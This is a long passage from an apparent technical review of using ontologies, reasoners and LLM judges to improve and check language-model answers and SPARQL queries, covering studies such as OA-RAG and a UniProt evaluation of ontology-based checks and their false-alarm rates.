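Monka and colleagues had a much smaller limit, since their version of GPT-4 could read only 32,000 tokens. To make the factory ontology fit, they first removed its comments and some of its axioms. They then tried giving the model only the parts each question needed. A program compared the question with every class and property by vector similarity, picked the 25 closest, and added their neighbours. The prompt also included an example query, either generic or from the same domain. Three experts scored the model's queries for 17 questions on correctness, from 0 to 4.

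| Ontology text in the prompt | Rating with generic example | Rating with domain example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ontology, reduced definitions | 2.54 | 2.70 |
| Relevant part, reduced definitions | 2.79 | 2.82 |
| Relevant part, full definitions | 3.14 | 3.35 |
| Relevant part, full definitions and generated descriptions | 3.15 | 3.18 |

Monka and colleagues report that narrowing the ontology to the relevant part improved correctness by 23.2 percent. This figure compares the first row with the third, so it includes the effect of restoring the comments and axioms. With the generic example, selection alone added 0.25 points and the fuller definitions added another 0.35. With the domain example, selection added 0.12 of the 0.65 points gained. Selection may help mainly by leaving room for fuller definitions.

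They also measured what share of the terms in GPT-4's queries exist in the ontology. With the generic example, this share fell from 95 to 85 percent when they restored the full definitions, even though the experts preferred the resulting queries. As with PGMR on Wikidata, using only real terms doesn't guarantee that a query is right.

Researchers disagree about whether a long prompt does harm in itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only blank space, and when the researchers hid the added text from the model but kept the same distance between problem and question.

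*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that content matters much more than length when a model only has to find a fact. Liu placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the right code at least 96 percent of the time. When the filler was similar statements, including some that gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Statements about the codes of other things did little damage. Liu also found that hiding neutral filler hurt performance far more than leaving it visible, which casts doubt on part of the evidence from Du and colleagues. But the same model scored 57.5 percent on an exam with neutral text and 36.0 percent with blank space, so length may still matter for tasks that require reasoning, such as writing a query.

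Neither study used an ontology, and Liu's retrieval results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. If the results carry over to ontologies and larger models, a large ontology should do little harm when every property has a distinct meaning, but similar properties such as `publishedIn` and `publishedInStream` would cause trouble even in a short one. The brain-scan results fit this view, since the complete ontology produced the best answers even though its prompt was ten times as long as the compact list's.

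Selecting part of an ontology risks leaving out a property that the model needs. For example, a query for the amount paid on an insurance claim has to use the property that links the claim to a loss payment, but the user's question may not resemble that property. Adding neighbours, as Monka and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. SAGA's filter, which selected Wikidata properties by type, also removed many that the correct queries needed.

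An agent that can query the graph can look up what the prompt omits, and a strong one may not need the ontology. On the UniProt questions of Orzechowski and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95 and 96 percent with no ontology, with the curated one and with one derived from the data. Gemma 4 31B scored 15.7 percent with no ontology, 44.4 percent with the curated one and 52.7 percent with the derived one.

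## Using a logical reasoner on medical and biological ontologies

In the pizza test, models with the ontology in the prompt gave erratic results when they had to combine several axioms. A reasoner combines axioms reliably, however many steps that takes. It can check a model's answer for contradictions with the ontology or derive the answer from the ontology.

### Testing an answer for contradictions

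Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, propose a loop that looks for contradictions:

1. The language model gives a short answer, using simple terms that the ontology contains.
2. A program translates the answer into a logical formula.
3. A reasoner adds the formula to the ontology and tests whether the result is consistent, meaning that everything in it could be true at once.
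4. If it is inconsistent, a program extracts a minimal contradiction, puts it into ordinary English and sends it to the model as an objection. The model then answers again.

They ask for short answers because of an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability *p* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, that probability is about 90 percent for 10 tokens and 37 percent for 100. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error, so it is probably too pessimistic.

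A minimal contradiction is a set of statements that can't all be true, but could be if any one of them were removed. The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do and where in the cell their products act, can provide an example. Deegan, Dimmer and Mungall (2010), in *Formalization of taxon-based constraints to detect inconsistencies in annotation and ontology development*, added rules that restrict some of its classes to certain groups of species. Lactation, for instance, occurs only in mammals. Suppose a model says that a certain chicken gene takes part in lactation. The contradiction consists of four statements:

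- The gene takes part in lactation (from the answer).
- The gene belongs to a chicken (from the answer).
- Only the genes of mammals take part in lactation (from the ontology).
- A chicken is not a mammal (from the ontology).

The program might then report a contradiction, because lactation occurs only in mammals and a chicken is not a mammal. The model has to choose which of its own statements to give up, but it doesn't have to read the rest of the ontology.

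Monti and colleagues report no experiment. They also doubt that a model will always interpret the objection correctly, because the language models of 2024 handled logic, especially negation, poorly.

The evidence is better for the check itself, used without a language model. Deegan and colleagues ran 445 such rules over about 1.66 million statements in which people or programs had assigned a gene to a class, and found 5,874 violations. Most concerned viral proteins that annotators had placed in a part of the cell without recording that the cell belonged to the virus's host. The check also found fruit fly genes that an automatic system had assigned to photosynthesis.

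### False answers that pass and true ones that fail

An answer can be consistent with the ontology and still be false. Suppose the model generates the claim that a mouse gene takes part in lactation, when the gene affects only fur colour. Mice are mammals, which lactate, so the reasoner finds no contradiction.

A bad translation can also make a false answer pass the check, as it can in GPT•LODS. If the program picks a mouse gene with the same name as the chicken gene, the reasoner no longer finds the contradiction.

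Mistranslation can also create a contradiction. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* (Mungall, Torniai and colleagues, 2012) discusses the word "tibia", which means a bone in vertebrates but a leg segment in fruit flies. If the program maps a true sentence about a fly's tibia to the vertebrate bone, the reasoner will report a contradiction because flies have no bones.

People make this kind of mistake too. Annotators assigned bacterial genes to the Gene Ontology class "sensory perception" because its definition seemed to cover any organism that responds to a stimulus. But the ontology places the class under cognition, which bacteria don't have. The editors removed the annotations and added the sentence "This is a neurological process" to the definition.

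Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Deegan and colleagues deliberately started with rules that were too strict and loosened any that flagged correct annotations. Their rule for photosynthesis at first allowed only plants and bacteria, and they had to add archaea and a group of single-celled organisms. Even the corrected rule flagged a virus that does carry a gene for part of the photosynthetic machinery. In the loop that Monti and colleagues propose, a rule like this would lead the model to change a correct answer.

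### What an ontology entails

*OA-RAG*, which Yang, Chen and Gao presented in October 2026, lets a language model query an ontology and the conclusions that a reasoner has drawn from it. Hui Yang and Jiaoyan Chen work at the University of Manchester. Yongsheng Gao works at SNOMED International, which publishes SNOMED CT, a large ontology of clinical terms and one of the three ontologies used in their tests.

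They illustrate the reasoning with two axioms about a university:

```
Graduate  ⊑  Student
Student   ⊑  ∃affiliatedWith.Department
```

The symbol ⊑ means that everything on the left also belongs on the right. The expression that begins with ∃ describes anything affiliated with at least one department. So every graduate is a student, and every student is affiliated with some department. Take any graduate. The first axiom makes this person a student, and the second gives every student a department. It follows that:

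```
Graduate  ⊑  ∃affiliatedWith.Department
```

The ontology entails this statement, meaning it must be true if the axioms are. Neither axiom contains it, so a program that only matches statements to stored triples, as GPT•LODS does, would not find it. The reasoner can't identify the department, because the axioms imply only that there is one.

Suppose someone asks whether every graduate has a supervisor. The axioms don't mention supervisors, so the reasoner returns "not entailed". Under the open-world assumption, this doesn't make the statement false, since the university may well assign every graduate a supervisor even if no one has added that rule to the ontology.

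An ontology can entail a statement, contradict it, or do neither. The consistency test detects statements that the ontology contradicts. OA-RAG identifies statements that the ontology entails and reports "not entailed" for the rest, whether they are false or missing from the ontology.

A reasoner can derive answers even in a simple logic such as EL⁺, which Yang and colleagues use to explain their method. EL⁺ can't express negation or disjointness, so if the university ontology used only this logic, the consistency test would accept the claim that every graduate is a department. The reasoner could still derive that every graduate has a department.

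### How OA-RAG answers a question

OA-RAG first has the language model reason about the question on its own and, if it can, draft an answer. The model then gets access to the ontology and can make up to ten queries, choosing each one after reading the results so far. It has three kinds of query:

- `DESCRIBE "Halothane hepatitis"` returns a card with the concept's definition, if it has one, its parent and child classes, its relations to other concepts and any further notes.
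- `ASK { "graduate" "affiliated with" "department" }` tests whether the ontology entails the statement.
- `SELECT ?x WHERE { ?x "affiliated with" "department" }` lists every concept for which the ontology entails the statement.

The model writes names in quotation marks where standard SPARQL needs identifiers. A program looks up the identifiers, much as PGMR does for Wikidata. If it doesn't recognise a name, it suggests the five closest names. The reasoner has already derived the relations between concepts and stored them as triples, so it doesn't run again for each query.

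A SELECT query returns nothing if the relevant fact is only in the text of a definition, which the reasoner does not use. OA-RAG then runs a keyword search over the cards and suggests the closest concepts, which the model can inspect with DESCRIBE.

At the end, a program discards error messages and empty results. The model then writes its final answer using the remaining results and any draft answer from the query stage. If nothing useful remains, it answers from its own knowledge. When there are results to cite, it also lists the ones it relied on and rates how well they support the answer.

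One exam question describes a woman with severe liver damage five days after an operation. She had received an inhaled anaesthetic and a blood transfusion. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first attributed the damage to the destruction of red blood cells after the transfusion. With its fourth query, it opened the card for halothane hepatitis, which lists the anaesthetic halothane as the cause and the liver as the site. It then changed its answer to the correct one, an adverse effect of the anaesthetic.

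The ontology supplied the link between halothane and the liver, but the question doesn't mention halothane. The model had to name the disease before looking it up and also infer that the patient had it, and no reasoner checked either step.

### Questions built from the ontologies

Yang and colleagues tested OA-RAG on the Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT and FoodOn, an ontology of foods. For each ontology, a program made 300 multiple-choice and 200 open questions by taking statements that the ontology entails and hiding one part. For example, it turned a statement from the Gene Ontology into the question of what "mesoderm formation" is part of. Multiple-choice questions had six options, and the model had to choose the two correct ones and no others. Open questions asked for concepts that satisfy two to four conditions.

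The researchers then made a second version of each ontology by moving many of the relations out of the axioms and into the definitions, where they were written as sentences. The information was still there, but a reasoner could no longer use all of it. They asked nearly the same questions again.

The table compares OA-RAG with the model on its own and with an agent that searches the same ontology as text. All scores are percentages.

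| Questions | Llama-3-8B alone | Llama, text search | Llama, OA-RAG | Qwen3.5-9B alone | Qwen, text search | Qwen, OA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, multiple choice | 45.1 | 45.0 | 62.0 | 56.4 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Original, open | 7.8 | 9.8 | 45.0 | 8.3 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| Relations moved to text, multiple choice | 45.4 | 48.1 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 73.7 |
| Relations moved to text, open | 8.1 | 12.5 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 32.9 | 23.2 |
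| Average | 26.6 | 28.9 | 44.3 | 32.5 | 49.7 | 59.7 |

On average, OA-RAG beat the text-search agent, the strongest alternative, by 15 points with Llama and 10 with Qwen. Its largest gains were on open questions about the original ontologies, where one query can compute the whole answer. One of these questions asks for biological processes that negatively regulate signaling and also regulate a particular signaling pathway. The query almost copies the question:

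```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x  "is a"                  "biological process" .
  ?x  "negatively regulates"  "signaling" .
  ?x  "regulates"  "cell surface receptor signaling pathway via STAT"
}
```

The test favors OA-RAG because the questions use the ontology's own names and relations, and a reasoner determined the right answers, so a model that always wrote the right query would score 100 percent on the original ontologies. Doctors and biologists don't phrase their questions in an ontology's terms, and they often want to know things that no ontology contains.

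The advantage depends on having the knowledge in axioms. When the relations were in the text instead, Qwen's score on open questions fell from 62.0 to 23.2 percent, below the text-search agent's. On the Gene Ontology, its exact queries found a correct concept for only 15 of the 200 open questions, down from 106, and it left 62.5 percent of the questions unanswered. The keyword search helped somewhat, since Qwen scored 17.8 percent on these open questions without it.

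Most failures occurred because the models didn't find the evidence. Across both versions of the ontologies, the models retrieved all the evidence they needed for 61.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions and 23.6 percent of the open ones. When they retrieved it, they usually cited it.

### Medical exam questions

OA-RAG was much less useful on questions not built from an ontology. Yang and colleagues tested it on 6,781 such questions from medical exams and research abstracts, with SNOMED CT as the ontology. The table shows average accuracy over the six sets of questions.

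| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.9% | 79.5% |
| OA-RAG's initial reasoning, without the ontology | 61.9% | 84.7% |
| OA-RAG | 62.8% | 84.9% |
| i-MedRAG, which searches medical texts | 64.7% | 85.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from having the model reason before it answered. Adding the ontology raised accuracy by 0.9 points with Llama and 0.2 points with Qwen. Qwen averaged only two queries per question, and 84 percent of them were DESCRIBE queries, so it mostly retrieved the cards and seldom queried the ontology for entailments.

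The content of SNOMED CT helps explain the small gain. It classifies diseases, substances and parts of the body, whereas many exam questions ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. It also has little text for a model to read. In *OntoTune*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025) counted 367,978 concepts in an earlier release, of which only 8,275 had a written definition. They used the same six question sets to test a different approach, training Llama on answers it had written with SNOMED CT's information in the prompt. Their best version averaged 58.7 percent without further training on medical questions, 1.8 points above the original model. They attribute the gain to better organised knowledge, since the ontology doesn't directly contain what such questions ask for.

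With Qwen, OA-RAG used 9,700 tokens and 5.8 model calls per question, compared with 96,700 tokens and 22 calls for i-MedRAG, which asks follow-up questions and searches textbooks over several rounds. Most of the extra tokens were text that i-MedRAG had retrieved. When the researchers limited i-MedRAG to the same 8,192-token window as OA-RAG, its accuracy fell to 66.7 percent. But the initial reasoning, which needs no retrieval, was nearly as accurate as either system with Qwen.

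The models are also small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and a model's built-in reasoning may do as well without an ontology. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran Qwen 3.5 9B with its reasoning mode on and no ontology. It scored 91.9 percent on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, using about 5,700 tokens per question. OA-RAG scored 86.3 percent with the same model, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of the questions and different settings. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study reached 94.7 percent, which leaves little room for an ontology to improve the score.

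Multiple-choice tests may understate how much an ontology can help. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three sets of exam questions, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. A model that must recall the name of a disease might benefit more from an ontology than one that sees the name in a list, but OA-RAG's medical test always included the options.

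### Four grounding levels

OA-RAG is designed both for accuracy and to show the user how strongly the ontology supports an answer, using four grounding levels. The examples here are invented and concern whether every graduate is affiliated with a department.

| Level | Meaning | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The answer follows strictly from the results | An ASK query returns "entailed" |
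| Supported | The answer follows by sound reasoning that interprets a text or adds the model's own knowledge | A definition says that graduates "work in their home departments" |
| Related | The results are relevant but don't settle the question | A card lists the kinds of student |
| Unrelated | The results have no bearing on the question | A card describes a grand piano |

The instructions to the model also apply the open-world reading. If the model answers that none of the options is right, it may rate that answer no higher than "related", because a result of "not entailed" doesn't rule an option out.

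The language model assigns the level itself, and no program checks whether an answer rated "entailed" really follows from the results, so the level is not a formal guarantee. For some questions, a program could check this by requiring a matching verdict from the reasoner. Across all the tests, Llama rated 70.0 percent of its answers as entailed or supported and Qwen only 53.2 percent, even though Qwen was right more often.

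The list of evidence is uncertain for the same reason. OA-RAG has the model list its evidence only after the answer is final, so the model can pick results that merely look suitable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured this problem in a different setting. They had an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked again. On two of three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage about one time in seven, although the original passage was still there. On a set based on other web pages, it did so only 2.9 percent of the time.

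Even so, the levels carry some information. On the medical questions, 94.9 percent of the answers Qwen rated as entailed were correct, compared with 82.1 percent of those it rated as supported and 72.1 percent of all the others. The last group includes answers with no rating and "unrelated" answers, which can easily be right when a question requires only arithmetic or careful reading.

The figure for entailed answers rests on few cases. Qwen rated 39.7 percent of its medical answers as entailed or supported, and its overall accuracy implies that fewer than 2 percent were entailed. The ten-point gap between supported answers and the rest is better established, but the ontology probably didn't cause most of it, since it barely changed Qwen's overall accuracy. Questions that match an entry in SNOMED CT may simply be easier.

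A user could still use the levels as a check by accepting entailed and supported answers and flagging the others. The published figures imply that, on the medical questions, this rule would flag about 70 percent of Qwen's wrong answers but also about 57 percent of its right ones.

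## How often ontology checks are wrong: a test on UniProt

An ontology check can flag a correct answer, and the model may then replace it with a wrong one. In October 2026, Orzechowski and colleagues tested how often ontology checks flag correct answers. They had seven language models answer questions about the protein database UniProt, then checked the same set of answers with each of several ontologies.

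Checks against UniProt's own ontology flagged 18.9 percent of the wrong answers and 16.8 percent of the correct ones, only slightly better than flagging answers at random.

### Published, derived and model-written ontologies

The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes. The data-derived ontology is a program-generated summary of the graph. It records which classes and datatypes occur with each property at least five times, so it describes how the data uses the vocabulary.

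Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other ontologies from a summary of the data, for less than a dollar each. It wrote three from the original summary and three from a version with masked identifiers, so that it couldn't rely on training data about UniProt. The masked ontologies included 87 to 90 percent of the data-derived ontology's domain and range pairs and added no others. They overlapped much less with the curated ontology.

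A program applies the same kinds of test with each ontology. Take a query that contains this line:

```
?protein   up:encodedBy   ?gene .
```

The program checks whether the ontology declares `up:encodedBy`. It also looks up the types of the proteins and genes that the query found in the graph, and compares these types with the property's domain and range. Other tests look for a thing that belongs to two disjoint classes, or a value with the wrong datatype. The Ontology-based Query Check, by contrast, reads only the query, not its results. If a query contains UNION or a subquery, the program reports "unknown" instead of passing or flagging it.

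### The questions and the artificial faults

A program generated the test's 210 questions from seven templates. A third are simple lookups, and the rest require combining several facts. The program also ran other plausible readings of each template against the graph. If another reading gave a different answer, the intended one had to be explicit in the question. This avoids the ambiguous questions that make many benchmarks hard to score.

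The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five open-weight models: Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each worked as an agent that could run SPARQL queries before submitting an answer. The seven models attempted each question three times, giving 4,410 answers, of which 3,383 contained a query that the program could check. The published figures imply that about 524 of these 3,383 answers (15.5 percent) were wrong.

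Because the models made so few mistakes, Orzechowski and colleagues also introduced faults into correct queries. Some faults used an invented identifier, and others swapped in a class, property or constant of a different type. The rest swapped one constant for another of the same type or changed the query's meaning, for example by replacing `MIN` with `MAX`. This artificial test covers 9,753 faults that changed the answer, plus 3,630 correct queries to measure how often a check raises a false alarm.

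Before running any test question, the researchers registered the comparisons they would make and the smallest differences they would count as meaningful. This prevented them from choosing favourable comparisons afterwards. All differences are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Registered comparison | Difference | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on correct queries, curated minus data-derived | +8.6 (6.0 to 11.2) | Yes |
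| Swaps to a different type caught, curated minus data-derived | −22.3 (−23.5 to −21.0) | Yes |
| False alarms on correct queries, curated minus masked model-written | +15.7 (13.7 to 17.9) | Yes |
| Accuracy with the ontology in the prompt, curated minus data-derived | −2.1 (−3.4 to −0.9) | Yes |
| The two are equivalent in the prompt, within 3 points | Qwen3.8: −1.1 (−4.2 to 1.9); Sonnet: −0.8 (−2.7 to 0.9) | No |
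| Combining the curated and data-derived checks improves net detection | −0.5 against curated, −10.6 against data-derived | No |
| A specific error message works better than a generic one | +0.2 (−3.2 to 3.1) | No |

The researchers had predicted that the last three comparisons would be inconclusive.

The first three rows compare the ontologies as checks on the artificial faults, and the design of that test favours the data-derived ontology. A program built that ontology from the same graph, so it can't flag any pattern that occurs at least five times in the data. The researchers also created the type swaps from the ontology's record of which classes and properties occur together, so nearly all the swaps produced patterns that the data doesn't contain. When the replacement was a close neighbour of the original in that record, the difference in catch rate shrank to −1.3 points (−2.6 to 0.1).

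Artificial faults also differ from the mistakes models make. Trying again whenever a query returned no rows would have caught 79.2 percent of the artificial faults but only 2.5 percent of the real wrong answers. The agents saw their query results before submitting, and nearly all the wrong answers they submitted looked plausible. The results on real answers were not part of the registered tests, but they are a better guide to how a check would perform in use.

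### Catches and false alarms on real answers

The following table applies the rates on real answers to 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong:

| Source of the check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers caught, of 250 | Correct answers flagged, of 750 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 47 | 126 | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 21 | 26 | 44% |
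| Masked model-written ontologies | 5.0% | 1.8% | 13 | 14 | 48% |
| Curated and data-derived combined | 19.5% | 17.8% | 49 | 134 | 27% |
| Empty result, no ontology | 2.5% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 | 89% |

A random flag would be right 25 percent of the time, so the curated ontology's 27 percent is barely better than chance. On the actual answers, fewer of which were wrong, 17.1 percent of the ontology's flags were right, compared with 15.5 percent of random ones. The confidence interval for the difference is −2.3 to 6.3 points, so the curated ontology may have had no advantage.

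The data-derived and masked ontologies do better than chance, but mainly because they flag so few answers. Both miss more than nine in ten wrong answers. Adding the data-derived check to the curated one caught three more wrong answers and flagged 28 more correct ones.

Claude Opus wrote three ontologies from the unmasked summary, and they differ widely even though the task was the same each time. Two caught 6.7 and 8.6 percent of the wrong answers. The third caught 43.4 percent but also flagged 24.3 percent of the correct answers. The choice of model matters too. On the artificial test, ontologies by Claude Opus flagged an average of 10.3 percent of the correct queries, while those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8 flagged about 60 percent. Developers therefore need to test a model-written ontology before using it as a check.

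The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong, so the same check is less useful for a better model. Without an ontology, Claude Sonnet answered 95.6 percent of the questions correctly. The curated check caught 7.1 percent of its wrong answers and flagged 17.4 percent of its right ones. At those rates, 1,000 answers would produce about 3 correct flags and 166 false alarms. The 7.1 percent figure comes from fewer than 30 wrong answers, but even catching every wrong answer would give only 44 correct flags.

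Checks for fabricated citations have the same problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6 percent of the false references in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the valid ones. At those rates, if one reference in 100 were false, only about one in 18 flagged references would be false.

People soon ignore a check that is often wrong. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that programs that comment on engineers' code during review at Google may produce at most 10 percent "effective false positives", meaning warnings that engineers don't act on. Google dropped an earlier tool partly because such warnings had made engineers lose confidence in it. The 10 percent limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, but every ontology check on UniProt far exceeds it. 83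 percent of the curated check's flags were on correct answers, as were 70 percent of the data-derived check's.

### Why the curated ontology flags correct answers

The curated ontology's tests can be switched on one group at a time:

| Tests in use | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Class membership, domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
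| All tests, including whether the ontology declares each term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The domain and range tests are the least useful, because their flags were right no more often than random ones. The tests for class membership and undeclared terms beat random flags by 8.0 points (1.8 to 15.3), although the test for undeclared terms also raised many false alarms. Checking the seven pairs of disjoint classes in UniProt's ontology added no new flags to those from the other tests.

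Two people independently examined 32 of the false alarms to find their causes, without knowing which model had given each answer. All 32 answers were correct. The two agreed on the cause in 28 cases, attributing 17 to an undeclared term and 11 to a closed-world reading. The sample was spread evenly over four graphs, so only about eight cases came from UniProt.

An ontology check raises a false alarm whenever a correct query uses a term that the ontology doesn't declare. The clearest example is Rhea, a graph of chemical reactions. Its ontology omits four properties that its documentation describes and its data uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each.

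In a closed-world false alarm, the check reports a missing type as an error instead of inferring it from the property's domain, as in the case of Tomas.

Some of UniProt's axioms also contradict its data. The ontology defines the values of `up:maximum` as floating-point numbers, but all 139 of them are integers. It also limits five properties to one value per subject, yet some subjects have two. For four of these properties, this affects 3,859 citations. The two people who examined the false alarms did not attribute any of the 28 agreed cases to such a contradiction, so contradictions were probably a minor cause. A publisher could easily find them, along with the undeclared terms, by comparing the ontology with a summary of the data before each release.

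### Wrong answers that fit the ontology

Accurate axioms would remove false alarms, but they would not help much with the errors that the checks missed. This table shows how many artificial faults of each kind the checks caught:

| Artificial fault | Queries that return no rows | Caught by curated | Caught by data-derived | Caught by masked model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
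| Swap to a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Constant swapped for another of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The checks did best on faults that usually return no rows, which a program can detect without an ontology. They caught none of the 245 changes of meaning. Suppose a user asks how many proteins have a known link to a disease. In an invented vocabulary, the query might be:

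```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?protein) AS ?n) WHERE {
  ?protein   ex:hasAnnotation   ?note .
  ?note      ex:disease         ?disease .
}
```

Without `DISTINCT`, the query counts a protein linked to three diseases three times, so the total is too high. Both versions of the query contain the same two triples, with the same classes and properties. The ontology has no rule about whether the user wanted to count proteins or links, so no test based on it can distinguish the two queries.

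The mistakes that models actually made were similar in this respect. The same two people examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, again from four graphs, and agreed on the kind of error in 41 cases. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. A query follows the wrong path if, for example, a user asks which compounds a reaction produces and the query looks up the compounds it consumes. Both properties lead from a reaction to a compound, so the types fit. The two people judged that checking types and declarations could catch almost none of the missed errors, even with a perfect ontology.

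This differs from the insurance test, where many of GPT-4's wrong paths violated a domain or range. GPT-4 could not run the queries it wrote in that test. The agents on UniProt could test a query and look at its results, so before submitting an answer they had probably corrected many of the errors that a structural check can find.

### What happens after a flag

When a check flagged an answer, the agent received an error message and tried once more. With the curated check, the retry fixed 28.3 percent of the flagged wrong answers and replaced 1.0 percent of the flagged correct answers with wrong ones.

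Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, give a formula for the overall effect of such retries, which they developed for SQL queries:

change in accuracy = (*T* × *f* − *F* × *c*) / *N*

Here *T* is the number of wrong answers that the check flags and *f* the share of them that the retry fixes. *F* is the number of correct answers that the check flags and *c* the share that the retry corrupts. *N* is the number of all answers. The curated check flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones, so the result is:

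(99 × 0.283 − 480 × 0.010) / 3,383 ≈ 0.007

Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points. The check's flags were barely better than random, but it still helped because the agents kept 475 of the 480 correct answers it flagged. If they had replaced 6 percent of those answers with wrong ones instead of 1 percent, the gain would have disappeared.

The same calculation for other checks, with counts derived from the published rates, shows that precision is a poor guide to the final effect:

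| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Fixed | Correct answers flagged | Corrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, specific message | 99 | 28 | 480 | 5 | +23 |
| Curated, generic message | 99 | 20 | 480 | 1 | +19 |
| Data-derived | 43 | 3 | 100 | 1 | +2 |
| Model-written from unmasked summary, first | 35 | 4 | 91 | 22 | −18 |
| Model-written from unmasked summary, second | 45 | 6 | 189 | 24 | −18 |
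| Model-written from unmasked summary, third | 227 | 70 | 695 | 42 | +28 |

The data-derived ontology's flags were right more often than the curated one's, but acting on them barely changed the results. The model-written ontology that flagged the most correct answers had the largest net gain, while the two that flagged far fewer made the results worse. How the agents respond to a flag matters at least as much as how often the flag is right. Each net change was under 1 percent of the answers, and each model-written ontology is a single example, so their order could easily change in another test.

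Naming the violation in the error message made little difference. With the specific message, the agent fixed eight more answers and corrupted four more than with a generic request to check its answer again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the second attempt, which could also explain the gains in the insurance test.

The curated check prompted about 579 retries for a net gain of 23 correct answers, or about 25 retries per answer gained. A typical retry used 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds.

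### A language model as the judge

Since the ontology checks never use the user's question, Orzechowski and colleagues also tested a check that does. They gave a language model the question, the query, its results and the answer, and asked it to judge the answer. The model that judged each real answer was the same one that had produced it.

The judge caught 40.3 percent of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as the curated ontology. It flagged 16.2 percent of the correct answers, about the same share as the ontology did. The judge's flags were right 31.3 percent of the time, 15.8 points above chance. On the artificial faults, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku as judges caught about 98 percent, including all 41 changes of meaning they were shown. A model that reads the question can detect that a query returns the largest value when the user asked for the smallest.

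But retrying did more harm than good. When the agents tried again with the judge's reasons, they fixed 40 wrong answers and changed 83 correct ones to wrong ones. Those 83 were 18 percent of the roughly 463 correct answers the judge had flagged, compared with 1 percent after false alarms from the curated check. Models may be more likely to change an answer in response to a plausible objection in ordinary language than to a reported domain violation, although the study didn't test this.

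Earlier research found similar effects. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of self-correction and found that it works well when reliable feedback comes from outside the model. The review found no study showing that it works on general tasks when the feedback comes from a prompted language model.

Hong and colleagues saw larger losses in text-to-SQL. One method, in which GPT-4o reviews and corrects queries, raised accuracy from 55.9 to 58.2 percent on queries GPT-4o had written itself. The same method lowered accuracy from 71.4 to 61.3 percent on queries from a stronger system, because there were fewer errors to fix and more correct queries to break. They also trained a separate model to detect specific kinds of error and corrected only the queries it flagged, which raised the stronger system's accuracy from 71.4 to 72.3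 percent.

The judge could still be useful if its flags went to a person instead of back to the agent. However, at the error rate in this test, about two in three flags would be false alarms. The judge also needs a model call for every answer, while the ontology checks need none.

### The Ontology-based Query Check on UniProt

Orzechowski and colleagues also ran two published checks on the same answers:

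| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were right | Difference from random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Check, all eight rules | 87.8% | 90.2% | 15.1% | −0.4 points |
| Query Check, rules for the WHERE clause | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% | +6.9 points |
| SPARQL-LLM's checker | 5.5% | 6.5% | 13.5% | −2.0 points |

With all eight rules, the Query Check flags almost everything, probably because two of the rules forbid identifiers in the SELECT clause. Allemang and Sequeda (2024) wrote those rules with business users in mind in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*. The UniProt test asked the agents to submit identifiers, so the rules penalised them for following instructions. The 90.2 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the check would perform in a company.

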